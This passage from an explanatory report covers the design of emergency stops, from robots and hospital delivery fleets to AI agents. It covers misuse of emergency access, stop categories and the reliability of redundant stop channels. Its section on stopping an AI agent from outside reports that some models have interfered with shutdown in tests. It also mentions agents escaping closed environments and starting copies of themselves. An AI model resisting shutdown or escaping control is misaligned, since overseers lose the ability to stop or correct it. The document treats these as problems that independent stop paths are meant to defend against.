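Some of the reasons respondents gave were unrelated to emergencies. Sixty-five organisations said they had used the function when the patient consented. Others had used it to train staff or to look up employees' health information. Only 14 gave no lawful reason, but OAIC cautions that respondents may have under-reported misuse because they had so little oversight. OAIC had chosen the organisations partly for their heavy use of the function, so the percentages don't describe Australian clinics in general.

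Hospitals have had a similar problem with automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription. Nurses can override this check in an emergency, but *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* reports that unnecessary overrides were frequent in the studies it reviews. The explanations include poor training, confusion about when an override is permissible, and queues at the cabinet. One proposed fix is to make sure that doctors write prescriptions in time, so that nurses have less need to bypass the check.

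Access logs go unreviewed partly because they are so large. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million log entries in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). At ten seconds per entry, reviewing them would take about 11,000 hours, or a full working week for some 280 people. Hospitals therefore tend to check the log only after a complaint, or when the patient is famous. The paper proposes using software to find ordinary explanations for as many entries as possible, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, so that people need to check only the rest.

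This would not excuse the Australian clinics, because 6,557 uses in a year is few for a whole country, and many of the clinics and pharmacies would have had only a handful of entries to read. A narrower override would also reduce the harm from each use that nobody reviews. For instance, the 2026 design in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* would open only the records relevant to the emergency, for a limited time.

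Staff can also misuse access without using an emergency procedure. In 2021 Huntington Hospital in New York notified around 13,000 patients that a night-shift employee had improperly accessed health records, according to TechTarget's *Insider threats*. The hospital dismissed the employee.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these cases have more than one cause:

| Case | No authentication | Stolen or stale credentials | Insider | One command reaches everything | Exceptions nobody reviews |
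|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish radio-stop, 2023 | Yes | – | Not established | Yes, within radio range | – |
| US train brakes, 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Stryker, 2026 | – | Yes, stolen | – | Yes | – |
| Norwegian hospitals, 2014 | – | Yes, shared and stale | Yes | – | Yes |
| Australian emergency access, 2018–2022 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Huntington Hospital, 2021 | – | – | Yes | – | – |

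A system has no authentication when it obeys a command without checking who sent it. The two train systems, which both used radio, are the only clear examples here. A better password policy would not have helped, because neither system used a password.

Systems that check identity can still be abused through stolen credentials, or through stale ones that remain valid after their owners stop needing them. None of the four Norwegian trusts had a routine for ending employees' access when they changed departments, and one employee at St. Olavs Hospital had not changed a password in nine years. Some staff had access rights they didn't know about, so they were unlikely to notice if somebody else used them.

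An insider is someone who is authorized to use a system but uses it for the wrong purpose. Stricter identity checks do not help, because the system has already identified the person correctly. The term covers both the curious employee at Huntington and the Australian pharmacist who misunderstood a button, though the first case may call for dismissal and the second for training. The Polish police officer is hard to classify, because he did not work for the railway and the reports don't establish whether his job gave him any equipment or knowledge he needed.

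The other two causes affect how much harm someone can do once they have access. At Stryker, one stolen account would have done little harm if it could have erased only ten laptops. In the Australian clinics, someone who looked at a record improperly could have been warned the next day, but could keep doing it for years if nobody read the log. Designers who don't know how an attacker will get in can still limit the reach of each command and have someone review its use.

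The causes are hard to tell apart during an incident. Suppose all 40 hospital robots stop. Someone in the car park may have forged a radio message, a thief may have used a supervisor's password, or the supervisor may have sent the command in anger. Nurses would see the same thing in each case, but changing the supervisor's password would help only if a thief had used it. To find the cause, the hospital needs to know which device sent the command and under whose name, and needs reason to believe that the person named was actually present.

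### How often this happens

Publicised cases show that a kind of abuse is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The press hears about a halted train within minutes, while an improper look at a patient's record may never be discovered. Suppose there are 10 unauthorised halts and 100 unauthorised readings of records in a year, and newspapers report every halt but only one in 20 readings. The public then hears of 10 halts and 5 readings, so readings seem half as common as halts when they are actually 10 times as common.

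The Australian survey suggests that such gaps are large. Sixteen organisations told OAIC they had found actual or possible misuse of the emergency function. The law required them to report it to both the agency and the regulator, but only six said they had told the agency and only five said they had told the regulator. The regulator could confirm only three of those five reports. A count based on its files would have missed most of the cases the organisations had noticed, as well as any that went undetected.

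The number of incidents depends on how one counts. The Polish stoppages could count as one wave of imitation, several separate attacks, or nearly 100 delayed trains. Attackers have reason to exaggerate, as Handala may have done with its claim of 200,000 devices, while victims may prefer to say little. Failed attempts rarely make the news, so successful attacks can't show how many attempts a good defence has stopped.

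To calculate a rate from incidents, one also has to know how often people use the control properly. ANAO could calculate a rate for emergency access because the central log contained both the overrides and all the ordinary uses. However, ANAO could not tell how many of the overrides were improper. The reports on the Polish trains don't give the number of genuine radio-stop signals, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of stops was false.

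By contrast, there are no known cases of anyone exploiting the American brake weakness. Perhaps nobody has, or perhaps attacks have gone unnoticed. A forged message that passes the receiver's only check looks the same as a real one, and a railway whose train braked for no apparent reason might well blame a faulty device.

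## Choosing what the system does when it is stopped

A train that brakes on a false signal stops on its track, where it is usually safe. Other systems become dangerous when they stop, because they fall over, block a road or leave a patient without treatment. Their designers have to decide in advance what the system does after the stop command and which parts still have power once it has stopped.

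### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power that drives the moving parts:

- In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once.
- In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under control, and the power goes off once it has come to rest.
- In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes under control and the power stays on.

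A manual from the motor maker JVL repeats the standard's description of category 0 as "an uncontrolled stop". Unless a mechanical brake engages, a heavy blade or wheel keeps turning until friction stops it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* therefore warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop.

ISO's emergency stop standard allows categories 0 and 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. A category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, whereas a category 0 stop cuts power suddenly and would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. For a fire, the article recommends category 0 because people have to get out immediately. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a fault can restart it. That makes it unsuitable for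 emergency stops, though it suits ordinary pauses, such as when an operator wants to move the machine a little at a time.

An emergency stop can also include other movements, such as a predetermined shutdown sequence or a reversal, both of which ISO mentions. Reversal might free a sleeve caught between two rollers. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards but never replaces them, so a hospital robot with a red button still needs a sensor that makes it brake for people.

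### Machines that need power to be safe

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its joints. If someone cuts the power in mid-stride, the robot falls and may hit the person who pressed the button. Conventional safety rules assume that a machine without power is harmless, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap."

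Researchers at Siemens had a humanoid robot carry small cubes around a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. When the robot received a stop signal, it stayed powered and came to a balanced stand in 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can topple the robot, so a slower stop is sometimes safer.

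The team also cut the robot's connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. These 12 trials show that such a stop is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 12.

The stopping time determines how far the light curtain must be from the danger. The standard formula is S = K × T + C, where S is the minimum distance, K is a person's walking speed (1.6 metres a second), T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain reacts. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.76 metres before adding C, already more than the shorter side of the work area. Their total assumes a normal radio delay,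 and if the delay reached the system's permitted limit of 192 milliseconds, T would be nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance before adding C just over 2 metres. The formula also assumes that the danger stays in one place, but a humanoid can walk towards the person.

The category of this stop is unclear. The researchers tentatively liken it to category 1, but the robot needs power to remain standing, and a stop that keeps the power on fits the definition of category 2, which is not meant for emergencies. The robot could instead kneel or sit before its power goes off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it would still have to be stable without power for the stop to count as category 1.

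A stop can also fail because it comes at a bad moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines V(x) as the probability that a stop succeeds if it begins when the robot is in state x, meaning its current posture and movement. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a stable stand within a set time without falling or hitting anything it shouldn't. The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses.

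The researchers estimated V(x) by simulating stops from many moments in the robot's work, recording which succeeded, and training a neural network to predict the result. While the robot works, the network triggers a stop when its estimate falls below α. A high α causes more unnecessary stops, while a low one lets the robot enter states from which it can't stop safely. Overestimating V(x) is the worst error, so the team ran extra simulations near the boundary between success and failure. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, point out that the method gives a probability, not a guarantee that a safety certifier could accept.

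Self-driving cars also need power to reach a safe state, because a car that stops dead in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Sun and colleagues cite pulling over to the roadside as an example of a "minimum risk condition", a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Pulling over requires working steering, brakes and sensors. If the steering has failed, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best option left, so designers need a ranked list of safe states.

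In medicine, the safe state depends on the treatment. A patient on a ventilator needs air even if the software that adjusts it has gone wrong. A sensible stop would halt the adjustments, keep the air flowing at a setting a doctor has approved, and sound an alarm. A radiotherapy machine should instead cut its beam at once. The patient will then have received only part of the dose, and staff need to know how much before they continue.

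### The missing standard for balancing robots

As of December 2026, there is no finished international safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

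ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics* page for the project lists it as a committee draft, so experts are still reviewing the text. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and a vote. DIN, Germany's standards body, plans to adopt it as a European standard too, according to its *Robotics* project page.

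Even then, the standard won't cover a humanoid in a hospital corridor. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and ISO lists medical robots as one example of what it doesn't cover. A revised standard for service robots is closer to completion. ISO's *Robotics* page for it shows a final draft awaiting approval.

China may set binding rules sooner. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. The consultation is about whether to start developing the standards, so the technical requirements are still to come. Until a standard exists, a buyer can ask the manufacturer for measured stopping times, including the time to stop mid-step with a full load.

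### How far a hospital robot travels before it stops

The invented hospital's delivery robots have four wheels and stand safely without power, so their main problem is distance. A robot keeps moving at full speed until the brakes engage, and then slows down. If its speed is v, the delay is t and the braking rate is a, it travels

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The brakes engage 0.5 seconds after a nurse presses the red button. A supervisor in the control room needs 4 seconds to notice the danger, select the robot and send the command.

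| Stop | Distance during the delay | Distance while slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red button, controlled braking | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m |
| Red button, power cut, robot coasts and slows at 0.3 m/s² | 0.75 m | 3.75 m | 4.5 m |
| Remote command, controlled braking | 6 m | 0.75 m | 6.75 m |
| Remote command, robot at half speed | 3 m | 0.19 m | 3.19 m |

Cutting the power at once triples the stopping distance if the robot has no brake that works without power. The red button should therefore trigger a category 1 stop, in which the robot brakes first and then loses power to its motors. When the robot is stopped by remote command, halving its speed shortens the stopping distance much more than doubling its braking rate. Doubling the braking rate reduces the distance only from 6.75 to about 6.4 metres, because the robot covers nearly all of it during the delay before braking starts.

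If a patient walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, she covers 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds that the red-button stop takes. Adding the robot's own stopping distance, the two need to be at least 3.9 metres apart when the nurse presses the button. The remote command takes 5 seconds to stop the robot, which increases the necessary gap to 14.75 metres, longer than many stretches of corridor.

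Any stop that has to prevent a collision must be local, meaning the robot can carry it out without the scheduler, the network or the control room. This applies to the red button, the sensor that detects people, and the automatic stop when a robot loses contact with the scheduler, when no remote command could reach it. The remote command is for harms that develop over minutes, such as the scheduler sending the wrong medicines to a ward.

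The control room could have two commands for the whole fleet. "Halt" would stop all 40 robots where they are, including any in lift doorways or in front of fire doors. "Park" would send each robot to the nearest marked bay before cutting power to its motors. Parking is better if the robots can still navigate, but only halting is safe if they are being stopped because their navigation is faulty.

The hospital also has to decide what happens after a robot has stopped. The brakes must hold without power if it stops on a ramp, but staff must be able to release them and push the robot away if it blocks a fire door. Nurses need a key that opens the drawers by hand, in case one contains an urgent medicine.

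### Partial stops for software

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, often by operating other programs. It can't fall over when it is stopped, and its operators can often stop part of what it does while the rest carries on. Hall quotes Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, who calls a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that one of the American bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, also distinguishes between throttling, suspending and shutting down a system.

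The hospital could treat its scheduler as such an agent and prepare six responses:

| Response | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow it down | The scheduler may send out 5 deliveries an hour instead of 60 | Harmful deliveries continue, but fewer of them |
| Remove one capability | It can plan routes but no longer unlock drawers | It may do harm in another way |
| Revoke its credentials | Its login to the patient records stops working | A session that is already open may last until it expires |
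| Stop its output | It issues no new orders | Robots carry out the orders they already have |
| Return to an older version | Technicians reinstall last month's software | Old faults come back, and a thief with a stolen password can still log in |
| Cut its network connection | Its servers can't reach anything | Technicians may lose remote access as well |

The right response depends on the cause. Operators can fix a bad update by returning to an older version and shut out an intruder by revoking credentials, but neither step solves the other problem. When nobody yet knows the cause, slowing the system down limits the damage while people investigate. An hourly limit on erasures would have done this at Stryker.

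Removing one capability often disrupts the rest of the system least. If the scheduler starts putting deliveries in a strange order, the hospital can stop it from dispatching robots but keep its suggestions, which a pharmacist approves or rejects. China's planned ethics standard for humanoid robots would require a partial stop of this kind. According to 周 and 张, a user would be able to switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.

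TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists revoked credentials, isolation, brief pauses and hard stops among the available measures. It recommends controls outside the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can't ignore or disable them. It also warns that a fast response can interrupt legitimate work. Because of that risk, operators who have only a drastic option may hesitate to use it, which is a reason to prepare the milder responses as carefully as the hard stop.

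### Who can carry out each stop

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offer a scheme for organising these choices. An "intervention level" is a place where someone can interrupt the system, from the chips and buildings to the software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, and each offers narrow and broad "intervention actions". Applied to the invented hospital, the scheme might look like this:

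| Level | Owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | The hospital's server team | Switch off the scheduler's server | Cut power to the server room |
| Network | A contractor that runs the hospital's network | Block the scheduler's address | Shut down the wireless network |
| Software | The company that supplies the scheduler | Disable drawer unlocking | Disable the whole scheduler |

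In the table, for example, the supervisor who first notices a problem may not control any of the levels. If the contractor's office closes at six, the hospital has no network-level stop at night.

The scheme also matches actions to types of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that address filtering or restricted access could be enough against a malicious person using a commercial AI model. An agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, and more coordination between owners. The scheme helps people plan, but it isn't evidence that any of the actions would work against a capable agent.

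The CSET paper recommends answering four questions before anyone orders a stop: where the incident is coming from, what is the least disruptive action that would halt it, who owns that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it has worked. The hospital can answer all but the first in advance. For example, it can list the owners' night-time phone numbers and decide what would prove that the scheduler has stopped, such as ten minutes without a new order reaching any robot.

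A narrow stop is possible only if the system can already separate what should stop from what should continue. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by Alan Rozenshtein, the company couldn't check users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Similarly, if the hospital's scheduler didn't record batch numbers, the hospital would have to stop every delivery of a drug to stop one faulty batch.

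### Actions left half finished

Programmers call an action "atomic" if it happens completely or not at all. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic, and that stopping one midway can create risks of its own. In the Siemens experiment, Ding and colleagues note that interrupting the robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an uncertain state.

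Stopping a hospital's delivery system can leave work half finished. A robot might stop after a nurse has taken two of the three medicines in its drawer. If the scheduling software stops after deducting an antibiotic from the pharmacy's stock but before sending a robot, the records show the drug as gone while the patient is still waiting. If it stops after sending the robot but before recording the delivery, it may send a second dose when it restarts.

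Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exits in advance, meaning what the machine should do if it has to stop at a given point in its task. For each step, the hospital can choose between three kinds of exit:

- **Finish.** A robot that is halfway through a lift door drives out before it parks.
- **Undo.** The scheduler returns the antibiotic to the stock list if no robot has left the pharmacy.
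- **Freeze and report.** A robot with a half-empty drawer locks it and asks a nurse to check the contents.

Giving each order a unique number prevents double deliveries. If the restarted scheduler sends order 5127 again, the robots and the pharmacy can detect from the number that the order was already filled.

These exits suit a planned stop or a withdrawal of permission, which Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes from a fault or a hazard. For example, the hospital may withdraw a robot's permission to enter a ward because of an infection there, even though the robot has no fault. The robot can then take a minute to leave. If a nurse presses the red button, it has to brake at once, even in a lift doorway, and people deal with the unfinished task afterwards.

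### Services that depend on the stopped system

A stop can harm people who never come near the system. McEachran warns that an AI kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and says organisations need a plan for this. For machinery, ISO normally requires an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but it allows smaller zones where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards. It must be easy to tell at each button which zone it will stop.

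The hospital can map the dependencies by first listing everyone and everything served by the robots or the scheduler. For each entry, it records how long the recipient can manage without the service, what replaces it and who gives the warning. It then does the same for those who depend on the recipients, because an operating theatre that never uses a robot directly may still rely on a ward that does.

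| What depends on the system | How long it can wait | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ward waiting for an urgent antibiotic | Minutes | Porter |
| Ward waiting for routine tablets | Hours | Porter, after the urgent deliveries |
| Lift that the scheduler has reserved for a robot | Minutes | Reservation that expires by itself |
| Pharmacy stock list | Until the next order | Count by hand |

The substitutes need enough capacity. If the robots make 60 deliveries an hour at the busiest time and a porter can make six, replacing them takes ten porters. With four on duty, the hospital can make 24 deliveries an hour, and the backlog grows by 36 every hour. The porters then need to know which medicines can't wait. If that list exists only in the scheduler, they can't get it while the scheduler is stopped, so the pharmacy should keep a recent copy elsewhere.

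## Building a stop path that works when the system has failed

If a stop runs inside the scheduler, nobody can use it when the scheduler freezes. The stop path is everything between the person who gives the stop command and the part that carries it out. All of it has to keep working during the failures that make people need the stop.

### Separating the stop from the system

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, the reliability researchers Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank that a control system fills by opening and closing a valve. If the valve stays open by mistake, the tank overflows. Engineers can prevent this with a protective system that has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. If the two systems shared a sensor, a sensor stuck at "half full" would both cause the overflow and keep the protective system from stopping it.

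In a hospital robot, the wires from the red stop button should run straight to the circuit that controls the brakes and the motor supply. If the button only sent a request to the navigation software, it would fail when that software froze. To check for independence, a designer can trace whether each likely failure of the robot, such as a frozen processor or a flat battery, would also disable any part of the stop path. Software updates are easy to overlook. If technicians install the same faulty version on the scheduler and on the server that relays the supervisor's stop commands, running them on separate hardware won't protect the stop path.

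### Letting a fault cause a stop

The designer of a hospital robot's emergency stop has to decide what happens when a wire breaks or the battery runs down. Usually, current flows through the stop button's contacts while the robot is working, and pressing the button interrupts it. Springs apply the brakes, and an electromagnet holds them off only while the current flows, so a cut wire or a dead battery stops the robot just as pressing the button does. If pressing the button instead completes a circuit, nobody will notice a cut wire until a nurse presses the button and the robot keeps moving.

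This design causes more spurious stops. It also doesn't suit machines that need power to be safe, such as balancing robots and ventilators.

Faults that the system detects are much less of a problem than hidden ones. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that when a safety function is needed often, engineers can neglect detected faults as long as the system then moves to the safe state in time.

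### Two channels that check each other

Even a well-designed circuit can fail dangerously. For example, a damaged contact can stick shut, so current keeps flowing when the nurse presses the button. Designers therefore often give the button two contacts, each with its own wire and its own switch in the motor supply. The switches are in series, so opening either one cuts the power.

Comparing the two channels can also reveal faults. Both contacts should open at almost the same moment. If one opens and the other doesn't follow within, say, half a second, the controller prevents the robot from restarting until a technician has found the fault. Without this comparison, the robot would still stop normally on its one good channel, and nobody would notice that the other contact was stuck and the hospital had no backup.

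### The latch and the restart

A latch keeps the stop in force after the nurse lets go of the button. On the button, the latch is a mechanical catch that someone has to twist or pull to release. In the circuit behind the button, it can be a relay (an electrically operated switch) that draws its power through its own contact. Once the current stops, the contact opens and the relay can't switch itself back on.

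Software also needs a latch, and the latch has to survive a reboot. If a robot stores its stopped state only in working memory, restarting it could set it moving while a technician has a hand near its wheels.

Because the ISO standard forbids a reset from starting the machine, the restart needs a separate control. The reset button should be where the person pressing it can see the whole danger area, and the controller should accept a reset only after the button is pressed and released. If holding the button down were enough, taping it down would cancel every stop as soon as it occurred. The robot should also fetch new orders after a restart, because its old ones may be hours out of date.

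### Heartbeats and jammers

A heartbeat is a short message that one device sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working and connected. Suppose the control room sends each robot five heartbeats a second, and a robot stops if none arrives for a second. If the connection fails, the robot will begin to brake about a second later. The program that handles stop commands has to send the heartbeats itself, because if a different program sends them, they can continue after the stop program has crashed.

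The waiting time is a compromise between avoiding false stops and stopping quickly. If each heartbeat has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five particular heartbeats in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But 40 robots receive more than 17 million heartbeats a day, so the fleet would have about five false stops daily. Waiting for ten missed heartbeats would reduce this to less than one in a thousand years, though a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel another 1.5 metres before braking. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when a robot enters a lift, so the hospital should measure the gaps in its own building before choosing a waiting time.

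Stopping on a lost signal also gives an attacker an easy way to halt the fleet. A jammer, which is a transmitter that fills a radio channel with noise, can keep the robots from receiving their heartbeats. Someone using one in the hospital car park could stop every robot in range without a password or a forged command. Checking who sent a signal, the remedy for the Polish trains, doesn't prevent jamming.

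If the robots carried on without a signal instead, the jammer could block the supervisor's stop command while they kept moving. For a heavy machine among patients, that is the worse outcome. The hospital can still make jamming less disruptive:

- A robot that loses the signal can use its own sensors to park in the nearest marked bay instead of halting where it is.
- A second radio link on a different frequency lets the robot keep working until both links fall silent, and a stop command can arrive over either. The attacker then has to jam both.
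- After a short loss of signal, a robot can resume by itself if its path is clear. If every lost signal latched the stop, a few seconds of jamming could leave 40 robots waiting for someone to reset them, which would take one technician two hours at three minutes each. A press of the red button should always latch.

### How often a stop fails

Engineers measure a stop's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand define this as either the average probability that the safety function can't respond when needed, or the average fraction of time it is out of action. The measure suits stops needed less than once a year, because a hidden fault can then persist until the next proof test, which is done periodically to reveal such faults.

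Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur in one channel, and T the time between proof tests. Assume that the test finds every fault and that technicians repair it at once. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds if λt is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line from 0 just after a test to λT just before the next one, so its average is λT/2. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, explains the factor of one half as the expected time until discovery: a fault can begin at any point between two tests, and on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

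In a one-out-of-two design, either channel can stop the robot, so the stop fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability at time t is about λt × λt = (λt)². The average over the interval is

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

A two-out-of-three design stops the system only when at least two channels signal a stop, so it fails if any two channels have failed. Three channels form three possible pairs, which makes the average three times the one-out-of-two figure, or (λT)².

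Lundteigen and Rausand use a rate of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ faults per hour and a yearly test in one of their examples. A year has 8,760 hours, so λT is 0.01752. The three designs then have these averages:

| Design | Formula | Probability of failure on demand | Time out of action per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 77 hours |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 54 minutes |
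| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 hours |

At this rate, a single component would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, but testing is still worthwhile when there are many components. With 40 one-channel red buttons, the hospital would find at least one failed button in about half of its yearly test rounds, and on average that button would have been broken for six months.

### Causes that disable both channels

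The second channel makes the stop 86 times as reliable only if the two channels fail independently, and often they don't. Water can leak into the box that holds both circuits, or a technician can make the same wiring mistake in both channels. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. In the leak, the water is the root cause and the shared box is the coupling factor.

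A simple way to include these failures is to assume that a fraction β of each channel's dangerous faults strikes all the channels at once. Shared faults then behave like faults in one extra channel that has no backup, and they add βλT/2 to the average. If β is 5 per cent, this comes to

0.05 × 0.01752 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴

The remaining 95 per cent of faults are still independent, so their contribution falls slightly:

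| Design | Independent faults | Shared faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two-out-of-three | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Shared faults now account for 83 per cent of the total in the one-out-of-two design and 61 per cent in the two-out-of-three design. The second channel still makes the stop about 17 times as reliable as it would be with a single channel, but a third or fourth identical channel would add very little. Moving one of the circuits to a different box, or buying it from a different manufacturer, would probably help more.

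The 5 per cent is an assumption. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), on control systems in nuclear power plants, describes a method that grades a design from A to E on eight factors and adds up the scores. The resulting β ranges from 0.1 per cent, for the best grade on every factor, to 30 per cent for the worst. At 30 per cent, the second channel would make the stop only about three times as reliable. With the rate and test interval used here, shared faults account for most of the one-out-of-two design's probability of failure whenever β is above roughly 1.2 per cent.

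### What the simple formulas leave out

A stop path has several parts in a row, and the whole path fails if any of them does. When the failure probabilities are small, Lundteigen and Rausand estimate the total by adding those of the sensor, the logic and the part that carries out the stop. Suppose the hospital's robot has a one-channel button and one set of brakes, each with a failure probability of 8.8 × 10⁻³. Adding a second channel to the button lowers the total only from 1.8 × 10⁻² to 0.9 × 10⁻², because the brakes still have no backup.

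Running a machine while its stop system is being repaired also adds risk. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, with half the fault rate, hidden faults in a one-out-of-two system contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability that it fails on demand. Disconnecting both channels for a month-long repair while the machine keeps running adds about 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly 60 times as much. Keeping the machine stopped during the repair avoids this extra risk, so a robot with a faulty button should stay in the workshop until the button is fixed.

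The assumption that tests find every fault is optimistic. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) allows for faults that only a real demand reveals. For instance, a test with an empty robot may not show that its brakes are too weak for a full load. Suppose the yearly test of a single channel finds 90 per cent of faults, and the other 10 per cent stay hidden for the robot's ten-year life. The average probability of failure is then

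0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 ≈ 0.017

which is nearly twice the figure for a perfect test. Testing more often reduces only the first term.

### Spurious stops in the three designs

The design that stops most reliably when needed also causes the most needless stops. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while restoring the system as possible results of needless stops. In the hospital, staff who have seen many needless stops may start to reset robots without looking.

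If each channel produces false stop signals at a rate s, a one-out-of-two design has false stops at a rate of about 2s, because either of its two channels can stop the robot.

A two-out-of-three design ignores one false signal and reports the faulty channel for repair, so a spurious stop requires a second channel to give a false signal before the first is repaired. If each channel gives false signals at a rate s, the first failure occurs at a combined rate of 3s, and the chance that one of the other two channels fails during a repair time r is about 2s × r. The rate of spurious stops is therefore about 6s²r.

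If s is 10⁻⁵ per hour, r is 24 hours and 5 per cent of false signals affect all the channels at once, the fleet of 40 robots would have these numbers of spurious stops:

| Design | Spurious stops in the fleet |
|---|---|
| One channel | 3.5 a year |
| One-out-of-two | 7 a year |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 5 to 6 years |

Shared causes produce almost all the remaining spurious stops in the two-out-of-three design. Without shared causes, the fleet would have a spurious stop about once every 200 years.

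One-out-of-two suits the red button, because a false stop affects only one robot and a failure to stop could injure someone. Two-out-of-three is better for an automatic control that halts all 40 robots at once, for example when sensors detect a fire. With one-out-of-two, a single faulty sensor would interrupt every delivery in the hospital.

### Stopping an AI agent from outside

An AI agent's stop path has the same three parts as a machine's. A monitor or a person notices the problem, some logic turns the decision into a command, and another component carries it out. All three should operate outside the agent's process and beyond its permissions. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the stop path independent of the agent.

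If the hospital's scheduler were such an agent, its account should not be allowed to change its own permissions, edit the list of stopped programs or start a copy of itself on another server. The stop can then revoke the scheduler's credentials and cut off its network connection and computing power. The scheduler must not be able to configure the firewall that cuts the connection, and the firewall must also block connections that the scheduler opened before the stop. The software that runs the hospital's virtual machines cuts off the computing power by suspending the scheduler's virtual machine, so the scheduler can't carry out another instruction.

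Operators can also stop a system by letting its credentials expire. If the scheduler's login expires every five minutes unless a separate service renews it, the scheduler will stop when the hospital withholds the renewal or when that service fails. At 60 deliveries an hour, the scheduler could send out about five more before its login expired. A shorter expiry time would reduce that number, but brief faults in the renewal service would be more likely to stop the scheduler.

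These three methods back each other up only if they don't share a cause of failure. If one administrator's login controls all three, losing that login disables all three. Shared infrastructure can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage of about three and a half hours that began when a single maintenance job on a database knocked out both of its read replicas, the copies that answer requests for data. User logins and the authentication between OpenAI's own services depended on those replicas, so a stop command that needed the same authentication could have failed during the outage, when engineers might have wanted it.

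### OpenAI's 35-second halt

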